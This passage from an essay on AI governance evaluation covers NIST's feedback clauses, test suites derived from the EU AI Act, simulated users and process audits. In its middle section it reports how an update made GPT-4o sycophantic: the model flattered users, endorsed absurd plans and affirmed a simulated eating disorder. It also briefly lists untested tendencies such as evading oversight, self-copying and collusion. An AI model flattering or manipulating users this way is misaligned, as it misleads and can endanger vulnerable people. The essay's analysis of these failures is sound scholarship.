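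However, testers can only seed faults they have thought of, which is partly why Li and colleagues chose to record their own errors. An engineer who had never considered email changes wouldn't have seeded a fault in that part of the system.

### Who chooses the next metric?

A capable language model could also help reassess metrics. From a year of release notes and complaints, it could detect that the excessive-agency score no longer makes sense and generate ten replacements. It might well do this better than a busy product team. The authority would still have to choose among the replacements, based partly on which errors it is willing to accept.

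Suppose the authority is considering two identity checks for tenants who want to change their email address. Out of 1,000 requests, the strict check lets through two impostors but turns away 40 genuine tenants, many of whom have lost their phones. The lenient check lets through six impostors and turns away ten genuine tenants. The strict check is better if the authority's main metric is fraud, and the lenient one is better if it is access to the service. More testing would make these numbers more precise, but it wouldn't determine how many genuine tenants the authority should be willing to turn away to stop one impostor.

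Someone has to make that decision and answer for it when a tenant objects. At the housing authority, that person shouldn't be a manager whose bonus depends on the old pass rate. The person also needs enough authority to act on the decision, because a new metric can make a passing product fail the week before a release. In its advice on tracking risks, NIST suggests documenting who is responsible for investigating a concern and whether they can "modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI".

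## What is lost when the clause requires feedback from affected people?

The housing authority's choice between a strict and a lenient identity check mostly affects tenants, who had no part in making it. A tenant who has lost her phone and can't change her email address may be the first to notice that the strict check is too strict. Under MEASURE 3.3, she should be able to report the problem and appeal, and the authority should use her feedback in its evaluation metrics.

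### The links in a feedback process

A complaint changes something only if every step in the process works. NIST covers the steps in several clauses, and its Playbook adds suggestions. Winters and Fergusson (2023) sorted those suggestions in *Framing the Risk Management Framework* for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group.

| Link | Where NIST covers it | Evidence at the housing authority |
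|---|---|---|
| People know of a channel | Playbook on MEASURE 3.3: measure awareness and participation rates | A survey that includes tenants who never complained |
| Intake | MEASURE 3.3; GOVERN 5.1, on collecting outside feedback | A log of calls, letters and emails |
| Answer or appeal | MEASURE 3.3; the Playbook adds analyzing appeals and their results | Dated replies to tenants |
| Decision | GOVERN 5.1, on considering and prioritizing feedback | The officer's name and reasons, and a corrected bill |
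| Change to the system or its metrics | GOVERN 5.2; MEASURE 3.3 | A new test or product change that a reader can trace to complaints |

Under MEASURE 4.1 to 4.3, by contrast, the organization initiates the consultation. Under MEASURE 4.2, for example, it uses input from domain experts to check whether the system performs consistently as intended. Only MEASURE 4.3 explicitly mentions affected communities.

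Suppose 20 tenants receive a wrong rent balance. Twelve of them know about the appeals office, six write to it, five get a reply and four get a corrected bill. One case reaches the staff who maintain the tests. The office can truthfully report that it fixed two-thirds of the complaints it received, but 16 of the 20 tenants still have a wrong balance.

An output test doesn't check any of these links, whether the prompt is a request for the appeals address or, as in Promptfoo's preset, a request to phone a plumber. The test writer also decides in advance what counts as a problem, while a person with a complaint can raise something nobody considered. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user asked for a log of changes before each update and the option to defer or decline it. That complaint is about how OpenAI runs its product, so it would still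 apply if every reply from the model were perfect.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

The thread was about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company weighed test results against people's judgment.

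Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, or automated tests on fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, including those for the model's behavior. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to small groups of users and compare the results, and users seemed to like the new model. But some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to it said it "felt" slightly off.

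OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published principles for model behavior discouraged it. The company had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The winning version, known internally as HH, had made users more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. This difference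 matters because a concern is harder to dismiss when it is identified as sycophancy than when it is a vague feeling.

Users identified the problem immediately. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. The programmer Willison (2025) relayed a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had called an absurd business idea genius and suggested spending $30,000 on it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more serious case, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for and received affirmations celebrating hunger.

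By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI believes user feedback also contributed, because a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records that a user liked a reply, but the user can't add that the flattery is becoming a problem. The A/B tests had the same weakness. OpenAI had heard from many users before the launch, but only through measures it had chosen.

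On May 2, OpenAI announced changes to its procedures. It promised to:

- treat problems such as deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- add sycophancy tests to its launch process;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model and comment before release;
- explain known limitations when it announces updates.

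These were promises, and the same commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo setting a goal of increasing daily active users 5 percent by the end of the year.

In defense of output tests, a sycophancy test like the one Anthropic developed in 2022 might have stopped OpenAI's launch. But somebody first has to decide that a test is needed, and here testers and users prompted that decision. Their complaints eventually changed both the system and its metrics, as the last link requires. The complaints were also very public, and a housing authority's tenants are unlikely to create enough public pressure to make it act within days.

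### Simulated users

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. Simulated users can hold a conversation, complain and rate the service, and a developer can run thousands of them overnight. The value of this automated feedback depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how closely simulated users resemble real people. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders for a simulated customer. They had 451 people take the customer's place on 165 tasks, then compared the conversations with those of 31 simulated users, keeping the agent the same. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human behavior and ratings, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while people compared with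 other people scored 92.7.

The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0 percent of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3 percent of real customers' messages. Simulated customers also tended to give more information at the start and push back less when something went wrong. The agent succeeded on 63.6 percent of tasks with people and on as many as 77.8 percent with simulated customers.

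The benchmark's automatic pass-or-fail check poorly predicted participants' judgments. They judged 70.6 percent of failed conversations successful, and 33 percent of passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement may come from known faults in τ-bench. The participants were also playing a role and had nothing at stake, so the study may understate how angry a customer with a real problem would be.

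Simulated users match some groups worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete τ-bench's retail tasks. The table shows results for US speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The error is the average gap, across six levels of difficulty, between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users.

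| Age | Success with SAE speakers | Error | Success with AAVE speakers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 points | 39.9% | 21.6 points |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people, so its figures are less certain, but the difference between the dialects was statistically significant overall. Among people aged 18 to 34, simulated users matched Indian participants as badly as they matched AAVE speakers. The study used the same simulated users for every group and didn't test whether instructing a model to use a particular dialect would help. An authority that relied on simulated users could easily miss that its chatbot works badly for older Black tenants.

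Checking a simulated user's quality is difficult too. For *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately spoiled simulated users in ten ways, such as changing their goals or telling them to approve broken work. They then applied four published methods for judging simulated users. Three detected five or six of the faults, and the fourth detected none. Some overall scores were higher for the users who approved broken work. The researchers' own method detected all ten, but they had designed both the method and the faults.

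### Simulated communities

An organization might be tempted to handle MEASURE 4.3's consultation with affected communities by asking a language model what elderly tenants or disabled applicants think.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Some people answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they didn't belong to. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, answered a question about immigration by mentioning that it couldn't see crowds at the border. The models also flattened groups, meaning that their answers varied too little within a group.

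Newer models still have serious problems predicting how people will answer surveys. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents and had them predict the answers. They compared the models with a lookup table of the most common answer among similar people. On US social attitudes, the table was right 58.9 percent of the time, and the best model only tied with it. On values in 63 countries, the table was right 38.8 percent of the time, while the models scored 17.0 to 24.9 percent when they had to give a single answer.

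The models were better at estimating how a whole population's answers were distributed, especially when asked for probabilities. They were bad at the differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent of the variation in the simulated answers. Chen and colleagues describe this as caricature, the opposite of flattening. The two are less opposed than that suggests, because their measure is

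share explained = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups).

Suppose tenants under 60 give the repairs service an average rating of 4, and tenants over 60 give it a 6. The two groups are the same size, and the variance within each is 9. The variance between the groups is 1, so age explains 10 percent of the variation. If simulated tenants keep the same averages but agree more with others of their age, and the variance within each group falls to 1, age explains 50 percent. Flattening within groups can therefore produce caricature even when the gap between them stays the same. In the study, the gaps between groups also grew, typically two- to fourfold.

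Other research has found that identity has too little effect on models' answers. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which used different surveys and a different measure, replacing a respondent's entire demographic identity changed the model's answers by less than 2 percent of their error. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports that one simulation method produced claims with a single viewpoint for half of the questions, whatever the demographics. An organization therefore can't apply a standard correction for exaggeration, because without answers from real tenants it wouldn't know whether its simulated tenants exaggerated or understated the effect of identity.

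### A stress test with simulated staff

Researchers have also used simulation to study the NIST framework itself. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) had GPT-5.5 play four roles at a consumer lender: a senior executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the owner of an AI system. In each role, the model applied the framework to three difficult situations for each of two kinds of lending software. It gave five responses for each combination, 120 in all, and a language model scored them.

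All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the role and identifying who was responsible for what. The scorer then judged whether the proposed work would improve the organization's ability to notice, decide or correct something. All 30 of the senior executive's responses met this standard, as did 18 of the line executive's, six of the middle manager's and three of the system owner's. Only 22 of the 120 met the further standard of plausibly reducing risk.

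Simons and Broniatowski conclude that authority matters more than understanding, because the staff who see a problem first often can't act on it. This plausibly explains how a complaint gets stuck between intake and a decision. But a response could score well only if it connected the work to someone with authority, so the scoring put junior roles at a disadvantage. The researchers say they weren't trying to predict how real staff would behave, and they call the simulated staff's knowledge of their organization overly optimistic. They want to repeat the test with people.

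One situation in the simulation was a weakly justified decision against a borrower, but no borrower took part. A real borrower might have disputed the facts or said that the appeal form was impossible to find. The study can suggest where a warning might stop inside a company, but it can't provide evidence about MEASURE 3.3's channel for people outside it.

### Problems with real consultation

Asking real people for feedback doesn't guarantee that they have any influence. Sherry Arnstein, in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), ranked participation in US urban programs on eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Consultation is the fourth rung, which Arnstein classed as tokenism because officials could listen without having to act on what they heard. MEASURE 4.1 and 4.2 are at about that level because the organization seeks input but keeps every decision.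 An appeal under MEASURE 3.3 gives a person more power if the reviewer can reverse the outcome.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues made a related criticism of AI developers in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warning of "participation washing", in which a company involves people to make a project look legitimate without giving them real influence or recognizing their work. A housing authority could hold three tenants' meetings about its chatbot, photograph them for the annual report and change nothing. An assessor could detect this by choosing several objections from the minutes and checking what happened to each.

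Complaints also come from an unrepresentative group. Suppose 100 English-speaking and 100 Spanish-speaking tenants have wrong bills, and 20 of the English speakers complain but only five of the Spanish speakers do. In the log, errors would appear four times as common among English speakers. To correct for this, the authority could check a random sample of accounts and call tenants who never complained.

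This problem was more troubling in the GPT-4o case because some of the people at risk were delighted with the product. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one of the first warnings came in March 2025, when users sent OpenAI's leaders enthusiastic emails about their conversations with ChatGPT. The version that OpenAI restored in April dated from March and was also too flattering, but it didn't provoke the same outcry. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three deaths, though their count doesn't establish how many the chatbot caused. When OpenAI released a less validating model in August, some users complained that it was cold.

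An organization can't simply do what most complainants want. It also has to look for harm among people who are satisfied or silent, and have someone with relevant expertise judge what it finds.

### What simulation is good for

Simulation can still improve real consultation. Wang and colleagues accept it as a supplement to human participants, for instance in pilot studies. Before surveying tenants, the authority could have a model answer a draft questionnaire in 50 roles, then rewrite the questions that produced confused or identical answers. It could also use invented complaints to train new appeals officers.

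The authority can check any problem that a simulated tenant raises. If one says that the appeal form requires an email address, an employee can open the form and look. But if 50 simulated tenants raise no problems, the authority has learned little, because simulated users tend to be more agreeable than real ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing AI agents widely in simulation and having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. The developer then reports whether the main conclusions still hold. The housing authority could run 1,000 simulated conversations and invite 40 tenants to try the same chatbot, including some who speak little English and some who have appealed before. It should also leave time for the tenants to raise problems the tasks didn't cover.

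## What do test suites built from the EU AI Act do with requirements they cannot test?

A day with 40 tenants produces notes, objections and a list of things to fix, none of which fits easily into a report of pass rates. Anyone who builds a test suite from a law has to decide how the report will treat requirements that prompts can't test. Researchers from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI faced this decision in 2024, when they derived COMPL-AI, a test suite for language models, from the EU AI Act.

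### From legal text to benchmarks

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) started with the whole Act and collected its requirements for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, which can serve many uses. They restated each requirement in terms of properties that machine learning researchers already study, such as robustness or toxicity, and looked for benchmarks that measure them. They arranged the results under six ethical principles from Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory introduction.

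| Principle | Requirements with benchmarks | Requirements without benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; resistance to cyberattacks | Corrigibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Training data; copyright; user privacy | None |
| Transparency | Capabilities; interpretability; disclosure of AI; traceability | Explainability; summary of risks; summary of evaluations; general description |
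| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Bias; discrimination | None |
| Social and environmental well-being | Harmful content | Environmental impact |

The suite has 18 technical requirements, 12 of which have benchmarks. The researchers assumed they could examine only the model, not the software or staff around it. This makes the suite practical, since anyone with access to a model can run most of it. But it also means that the suite can benchmark an organization's duty only if that duty is restated as a property of the model.

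The requirement to disclose AI converts well into a test of model outputs. Article 50 requires that people who interact directly with an AI system be informed that they are doing so. COMPL-AI asks the model yes-or-no questions about whether it is human in 74 scenarios, some of them misleading, and scores the share of replies in which it denies being human. A false answer would mislead users about what Article 50 requires them to be told, so the test gives direct evidence of compliance. The evidence is incomplete because a chatbot could answer all 74 questions correctly and still never mention that it is an AI to the many users who don't ask.

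The copyright requirement loses more when it is turned into a test. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders who have opted out of data mining. COMPL-AI gives the model the openings of passages from copyrighted books and checks whether it continues them from memory. A model may reproduce nothing even though its provider ignored every opt-out, or reproduce passages because a provider with a careful policy missed a few books. The test measures memorization, which matters to authors, but it provides no direct evidence that the provider has the policy the article requires.

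COMPL-AI has no benchmark for corrigibility. Guldimann and colleagues took the term from Article 7, which lists factors for deciding whether a use of AI should count as high-risk, including how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. They explain that corrigibility has no clear technical definition and depends heavily on parts of the system outside the model. This is a good reason not to score it, since at the housing authority the appeals office, not the chatbot, reverses wrong bills.

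Explainability also lacks a benchmark, for a more technical reason. Providers of high-risk systems must describe any features that help explain the system's output, but Guldimann and colleagues found no rigorous way to explain what a large language model writes or to measure how good an explanation is. A model can produce a plausible explanation on request, but that explanation may not give the real reason for its answer. The researchers state the gap for both requirements and call for more research.

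### Human oversight and accountability

The first principle in Recital 27 is that people should be able to control and oversee AI systems appropriately. COMPL-AI derives no technical requirement from this principle, on the grounds that it concerns society and whole systems and imposes no requirements on the underlying model. That reading is defensible for a suite that tests only models.

One piece of oversight does return under another heading. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can correctly interpret its output, and COMPL-AI lists this duty under interpretability. It then measures calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and computes

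calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

If a model assigns 90 percent confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.20. A well-calibrated chatbot would help a housing officer decide which replies to check. But the officer might still lack the time to check them or the authority to overrule the chatbot, and neither would change the calibration score.

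Guldimann and colleagues drop accountability earlier, when they choose their principles. Recital 27 names it as a seventh principle, but they note that the Act neither discusses nor defines it there, so they proceed with six. They could have based a requirement on the accountability framework in Article 17, but no test of a model could check it.

These decisions affect how the results look. COMPL-AI's main results table has a column for each of five "actionable" principles and an overall average. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average of the 12 models tested, at 0.84 out of 1, and the two lowest scored 0.72. Every model scored 1 for user privacy because the benchmark couldn't detect memorized personal data in any of them, and every model scored 0 for traceability because none came with a built-in watermark. Human oversight and accountability contributed nothing to the average, so a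 reader who saw only the 0.84 couldn't know that they were missing.

Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI "is not an official auditing software" and that nobody should treat its results as legally binding. They wanted it to help developers assess their own models and to show regulators where better benchmarks are needed. It is better suited to those aims than to certifying a company.

### Duties that the Code of Practice puts on companies

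The researchers also hoped to inform the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts were then beginning to draft. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code was published on July 10, 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily, and those that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

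That chapter applies to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about five to 15 companies. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the chapter implements the Act's obligations by defining processes and measures. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced on the website of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, shows that many of these are tasks for people in a company.

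Independent review is one of these requirements. Outside evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, must normally test a model. The Code defines outside evaluators as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, which excludes colleagues from another team, whom NIST would accept under MEASURE 1.3. A company is exempt from outside testing if its model is similar to others already judged safe, or if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. After release, the company also gives some outside evaluators free access, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

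The Code also specifies who is responsible. A company can meet its commitment by assigning oversight of risk to a board committee or an independent body, and by having an executive who doesn't also run research or product development monitor risk management. To judge the risk culture, the Code suggests evidence such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Such a survey measures the institution numerically, using answers from its staff.

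Companies reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework has become inadequate. They also update their report on a model if, for example, the model gains new tools or if developments make earlier evaluation results less predictive of behavior outside the test.

The Code is weaker on feedback from affected people. It mentions user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and frequent dialogue with affected groups as examples of monitoring methods, but has no equivalent of MEASURE 3.3's right to appeal an outcome.

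Under the Code, companies can also use automated tests for lighter checks between full risk assessments. The full assessments need more rigorous evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behavior.

### Gaps among the things a model can be tested for

Some untested items in the Code are properties of models. An appendix lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities, or tendencies, as possible sources of serious risk. Of the propensities, COMPL-AI's benchmarks bear most directly on making things up, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. None measures whether a model can evade human oversight, copy itself or automate AI research, or whether it tends to collude with other AI systems.

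COMPL-AI came before the Code, so it can't have been designed to cover this list. But the same imbalance is common in well-known public benchmarks, many of which are made up of exam questions or short questions about stereotypes. Such questions are easy to write and grade in bulk. Evading oversight usually takes a sequence of actions, so to test for it an evaluator has to build an environment in which the model could take them.

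These gaps differ from the gap for accountability, which better tests could not close because a model's replies cannot show which executive is responsible for its risks. Better tests could show whether a model can copy itself, and the Code lists methods beyond question sets, including simulations and red teaming. A report that marks both items "not tested" should therefore specify whether each one needs a better test or a company record.

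### A bank's dashboard

VERA is a dashboard that the French bank BNP Paribas uses when reviewing language models before deployment. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) adopts COMPL-AI's 18 requirements and its division of them into 12 with benchmarks and six without. For the six without benchmarks, its main addition is a defined way to obtain some other kind of evidence.

| Requirement | In COMPL-AI | In VERA |
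|---|---|---|
| Explainability; corrigibility | No benchmark; a call for research | Named reviewers follow a written rubric |
| Environmental impact | A form about the hardware and power used in training | Software records the energy used by the test run |
| Summary of risks; summary of evaluations | A compilation of benchmark results | A responsible person completes a form |
| General description | A form | A responsible person completes a form |

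VERA labels the five that rely on people as attestations, statements for which a person takes responsibility, so that nobody mistakes them for measurements. The energy figure is a measurement, but it covers only the testing. Testing the model Llama 3.1 8B took 85 minutes and used 0.0169 kilowatt-hours, about enough to run a 10-watt bulb for an hour and 40 minutes. Training the model used far more energy, and the bank may have no way to observe that. Quériaux and colleagues call their figure partial, but a hurried reader could see it beside "environmental impact" and conclude that the impact is tiny.

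The dashboard was designed around how the bank divides its work. Engineers run the tests from a command line, model owners and business managers approve the deployment, and compliance or risk staff supervise the process. In one meeting, a reviewer asked which tests lay behind a score of 0.50 for disclosure of AI, and someone had to search a 209-line log for the ten relevant replies. In VERA, the reviewer can open a score to see the benchmarks behind it and an example of the model's answers. Each exported document also identifies the run that produced it, so a later reader can trace the figures.

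VERA still condenses part of the results into a single number, the Trust Factor, on a scale from 0 to 100:

Trust Factor = 100 × (0.35 × cyber resilience + 0.25 × toxicity + 0.20 × privacy + 0.20 × robustness).

Higher scores are always better, including for toxicity. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.375, 0.750, 0.728 and 1.000 on the four components, for a Trust Factor of 66.4. All four models in the trial had the same privacy score because that test scans invented banking documents, not the model. They also had the same robustness score because VERA had to use a simpler substitute test. Together, these two components added 34.6 points to every model's total, more than half of it in each case.

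VERA marks the substitute test in its detailed view, after a reviewer in an internal meeting mistook a score from such a test for a full measurement. Quériaux and colleagues describe the Trust Factor as a navigation aid, not a verdict, but it excludes the six requirements without benchmarks, so a model could have a high Trust Factor before any reviewer has opened the file on corrigibility.

VERA does not cover human oversight or accountability, because it inherited its 18 requirements from COMPL-AI, which never turned either one into a technical requirement. The bank could add them fairly easily, since staff can replace the file that lists VERA's requirements without rewriting the software.

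### What ten readers could find

Quériaux and colleagues tested whether people could read results more accurately in VERA than in the raw files. Ten employees answered six factual questions about a completed evaluation using the files, then six similar ones using the dashboard. The table shows how many of the ten answered each type of question correctly.

| Task | Raw files | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
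| Rank requirements by weakness | 3 | 8 |
| Find a requirement's score and margin of error | 6 | 8 |
| Identify the benchmarks behind a result | 5 | 8 |
| Count the benchmarks that ran | 7 | 3 |
| Count the requirements in each verdict band | 1 | 9 |
| Find one of the model's original replies | 5 | 6 |

Participants got 27 of 60 answers right (45 percent) with the files and 42 of 60 (70 percent) with the dashboard. Seven people scored higher with the dashboard and three scored the same, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.016). The median time per question fell from 56 seconds to 30. VERA's abstract presents this as a reduction in assessment time, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

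The exception in the table is the most relevant result for compliance. Participants were worse at counting benchmarks in the dashboard, which groups them under requirements, than in the raw log, which lists them line by line. The drop from seven correct answers to three isn't statistically significant by itself, but the grouping plausibly explains it. The evaluation they were reading had scores for nine of the 12 measurable requirements. Someone who can't easily tell how much testing took place is less likely to notice what is missing. Quériaux and colleagues recommend keeping the full list one click away from the grouped scores.

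The study has serious limits, most of which its authors report themselves:

- Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.
- The researchers prepared two sets of questions to alternate between the files and the dashboard, but because four people dropped out, eight of the remaining ten had the same set for the files.
- Links in the dashboard opened a view already filtered to the right item, which probably saved time.
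- Nine of the ten were AI researchers. The tenth gave up on seven of 12 questions and got one right in each half.

There is no evidence yet that VERA helps the compliance and risk staff for whom the bank built it. Starting a test was harder than reading one, and only five of nine participants managed it on the first attempt. None of the questions involved the review queue or the forms, so the study can't show whether a reviewer's judgment of corrigibility is any good. The four model runs in the paper didn't inform a release decision.

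### Singapore's process checks

Singapore's AI Verify gives process requirements more prominence. According to Shankaran, founder of CallSphere, the framework has 11 governance principles and combines technical tests of a system with process checks, for which a company supplies documents as evidence. An update in May 2025 extended it to generative AI.

The process checks and the technical tests now have separate tools. The AI Verify Foundation, the open-source community behind the framework, offers a web application called Process Checks (GenAI), which companies use to assess how responsibly they have deployed their language-model applications. Its Project Moonshot runs the technical tests and, according to the foundation, now includes a "Starter Kit" for testing the safety of such applications.

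For a clause like MEASURE 3.3, the housing authority could use a process check to record its appeals procedure and attach the log, and use Moonshot to test whether the chatbot gives tenants the right address. Keeping the process check separate from the test prevents a good test score from being accepted in place of the log, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the authority reads the log.

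The AI Verify Foundation has done more to bring outsiders into the technical half. Its *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot in which an external party had to test each application, but the rules limited the exercise to technical testing, "not process compliance". The foundation's accreditation program is also for companies that provide testing services. This is a sensible place to start, since a tester can examine a chatbot without seeing confidential personnel files, but it means that a company's account of its own procedures gets less outside scrutiny than its chatbot does.

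### Omit, mark, route or substitute

Suppose a suite covers 18 requirements but can test only 12. Its makers can treat the other six in one of four ways, and the choice changes the figure a manager will probably notice first.

| Treatment of the six | What the summary reports |
|---|---|
| Omit them | 12 of 12 requirements tested, or 100 percent |
| Mark them as untested | 12 of 18 tested, or 67 percent |
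| Route them to people | 12 of 18 tested, with six reviews open or complete |
| Give them unrelated tests | 18 of 18 tested, or 100 percent |

Leaving out requirements and giving them unrelated tests both produce a perfect figure, even though the suite has the right kind of evidence for only two-thirds of the requirements. Omission is the lesser fault because a reader who compares the report with the law can find the missing clauses, as with MEASURE 1.3 in Promptfoo's preset. An unrelated test, like the requests for a plumber under MEASURE 3.3, is harder to spot because the requirement's row still shows a result.

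Marking a requirement as untested takes almost no effort. ConstantX lists the NIST clauses it excludes and gives reasons, and Guldimann and colleagues mark explainability and corrigibility as untested in their paper. However, the mark has to appear wherever the score does, because a manager who receives one slide with an average of 0.84 won't see a caveat in the paper's third section.

Routing is the only one of the four that can produce the missing evidence, but it is also the most expensive. VERA needs reviewers with enough time and knowledge to apply the rubric well. If they lack either, the bank will collect completed forms that reveal little about its models. A dashboard showing six finished reviews could then look better than a report that accurately lists six gaps.

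No published study seems to have compared how readers interpret the four treatments. On the available evidence, marking is a reasonable minimum for any tool, and routing is better where an organization can name someone suitable. For MEASURE 3.3, the housing authority's report could show "no automated test", the name of the appeals officer, and a date by which the officer will supply last quarter's log. The row should stay open until the log arrives, regardless of the chatbot's score.

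## Do audits of an organization's processes do better?

An auditor who receives the housing authority's appeals log might find 40 appeals in it, each with a date, a decision and a signature. The log could look the same whether the office read every appeal carefully or an officer rejected them all without opening the files. Sociologists and accounting scholars have studied gaps like this between records and practice since the 1970s, and their work casts doubt on the view that process audits are the sound alternative to output tests.

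### Offices that exist to be seen

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations adopt many of their offices and procedures because outsiders expect them to. A company with a safety committee looks responsible, which helps it win customers and funding whether or not the committee makes anything safer.

The formal structure an organization is expected to have often doesn't suit its work. Meyer and Rowan thought organizations usually deal with this by "decoupling", which means keeping the formal structure while letting daily work differ from it. Managers then have a reason to avoid close inspection, because it would record the mismatch. They set vague goals and count activity instead of results. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients without necessarily curing them, and "schools produce students, not learning". Accrediting agencies, trustees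 and government departments often go along with this by accepting credentials at face value, since checking them would be awkward and expensive.

Meyer and Rowan expected more ceremony where results are hard to judge. AI governance fits that description, because it's hard to tell whether a review board made a chatbot safer, even though it's easy to check that the board met. Their paper is theoretical and has no new data on how common decoupling is. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse, and thought mutual confidence might get people to do their best work.

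Meyer and Rowan's account also gives a reason for using output tests. They observed that decoupled organizations tend to eliminate data on technical performance or make it hard to see. A pass rate on the privacy test is that kind of data, and the authority's staff would find it harder to ignore than a gap in the minutes.

### Making an organization auditable

Michael Power, an accounting professor, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread through British hospitals, universities and local government in the 1980s and early 1990s. Auditors couldn't watch every operation or lecture, so they increasingly examined the organization's own systems for controlling its work. Organizations therefore changed so that these systems produced things an auditor could check, such as written objectives, completed forms and performance figures.

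Power saw two ways for audits to go wrong. A special unit may handle the audit while everyone else carries on as before, much as Meyer and Rowan would predict. Or staff may change their work too much to suit the audit. Suppose an appeals officer used to phone tenants and settle simple billing mistakes in five minutes. If the auditor counts only written decisions, the officer may start sending every tenant a form, which improves the log but makes tenants wait longer. Power was interpreting British experience and didn't measure how often audits have these effects, but the mechanism is plausible wherever staff know what the auditor will count.

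The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this problem in the courts. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination but doesn't detail what employers must do to prevent it. Edelman explains in *Working Law* (2016) that employers responded with written policies, equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Some of these worked and others were symbolic, but judges came to treat their existence as evidence of fair treatment. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman and colleagues (2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures without asking whether they were adequate.

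NIST's clauses are just as open to this. The wording "processes are established" lets a company decide what counts as a process. A customer or regulator who sees the same kind of document from every company may come to treat producing that document as the requirement.

Some structures do have effects. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, studied 708 private US workplaces over three decades. Diversity training and diversity evaluations did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making particular people or committees responsible for progress did considerably more. An auditor who gives "training held" and "officer appointed" equal weight would miss that difference.

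### Bamberger on compliance software in finance

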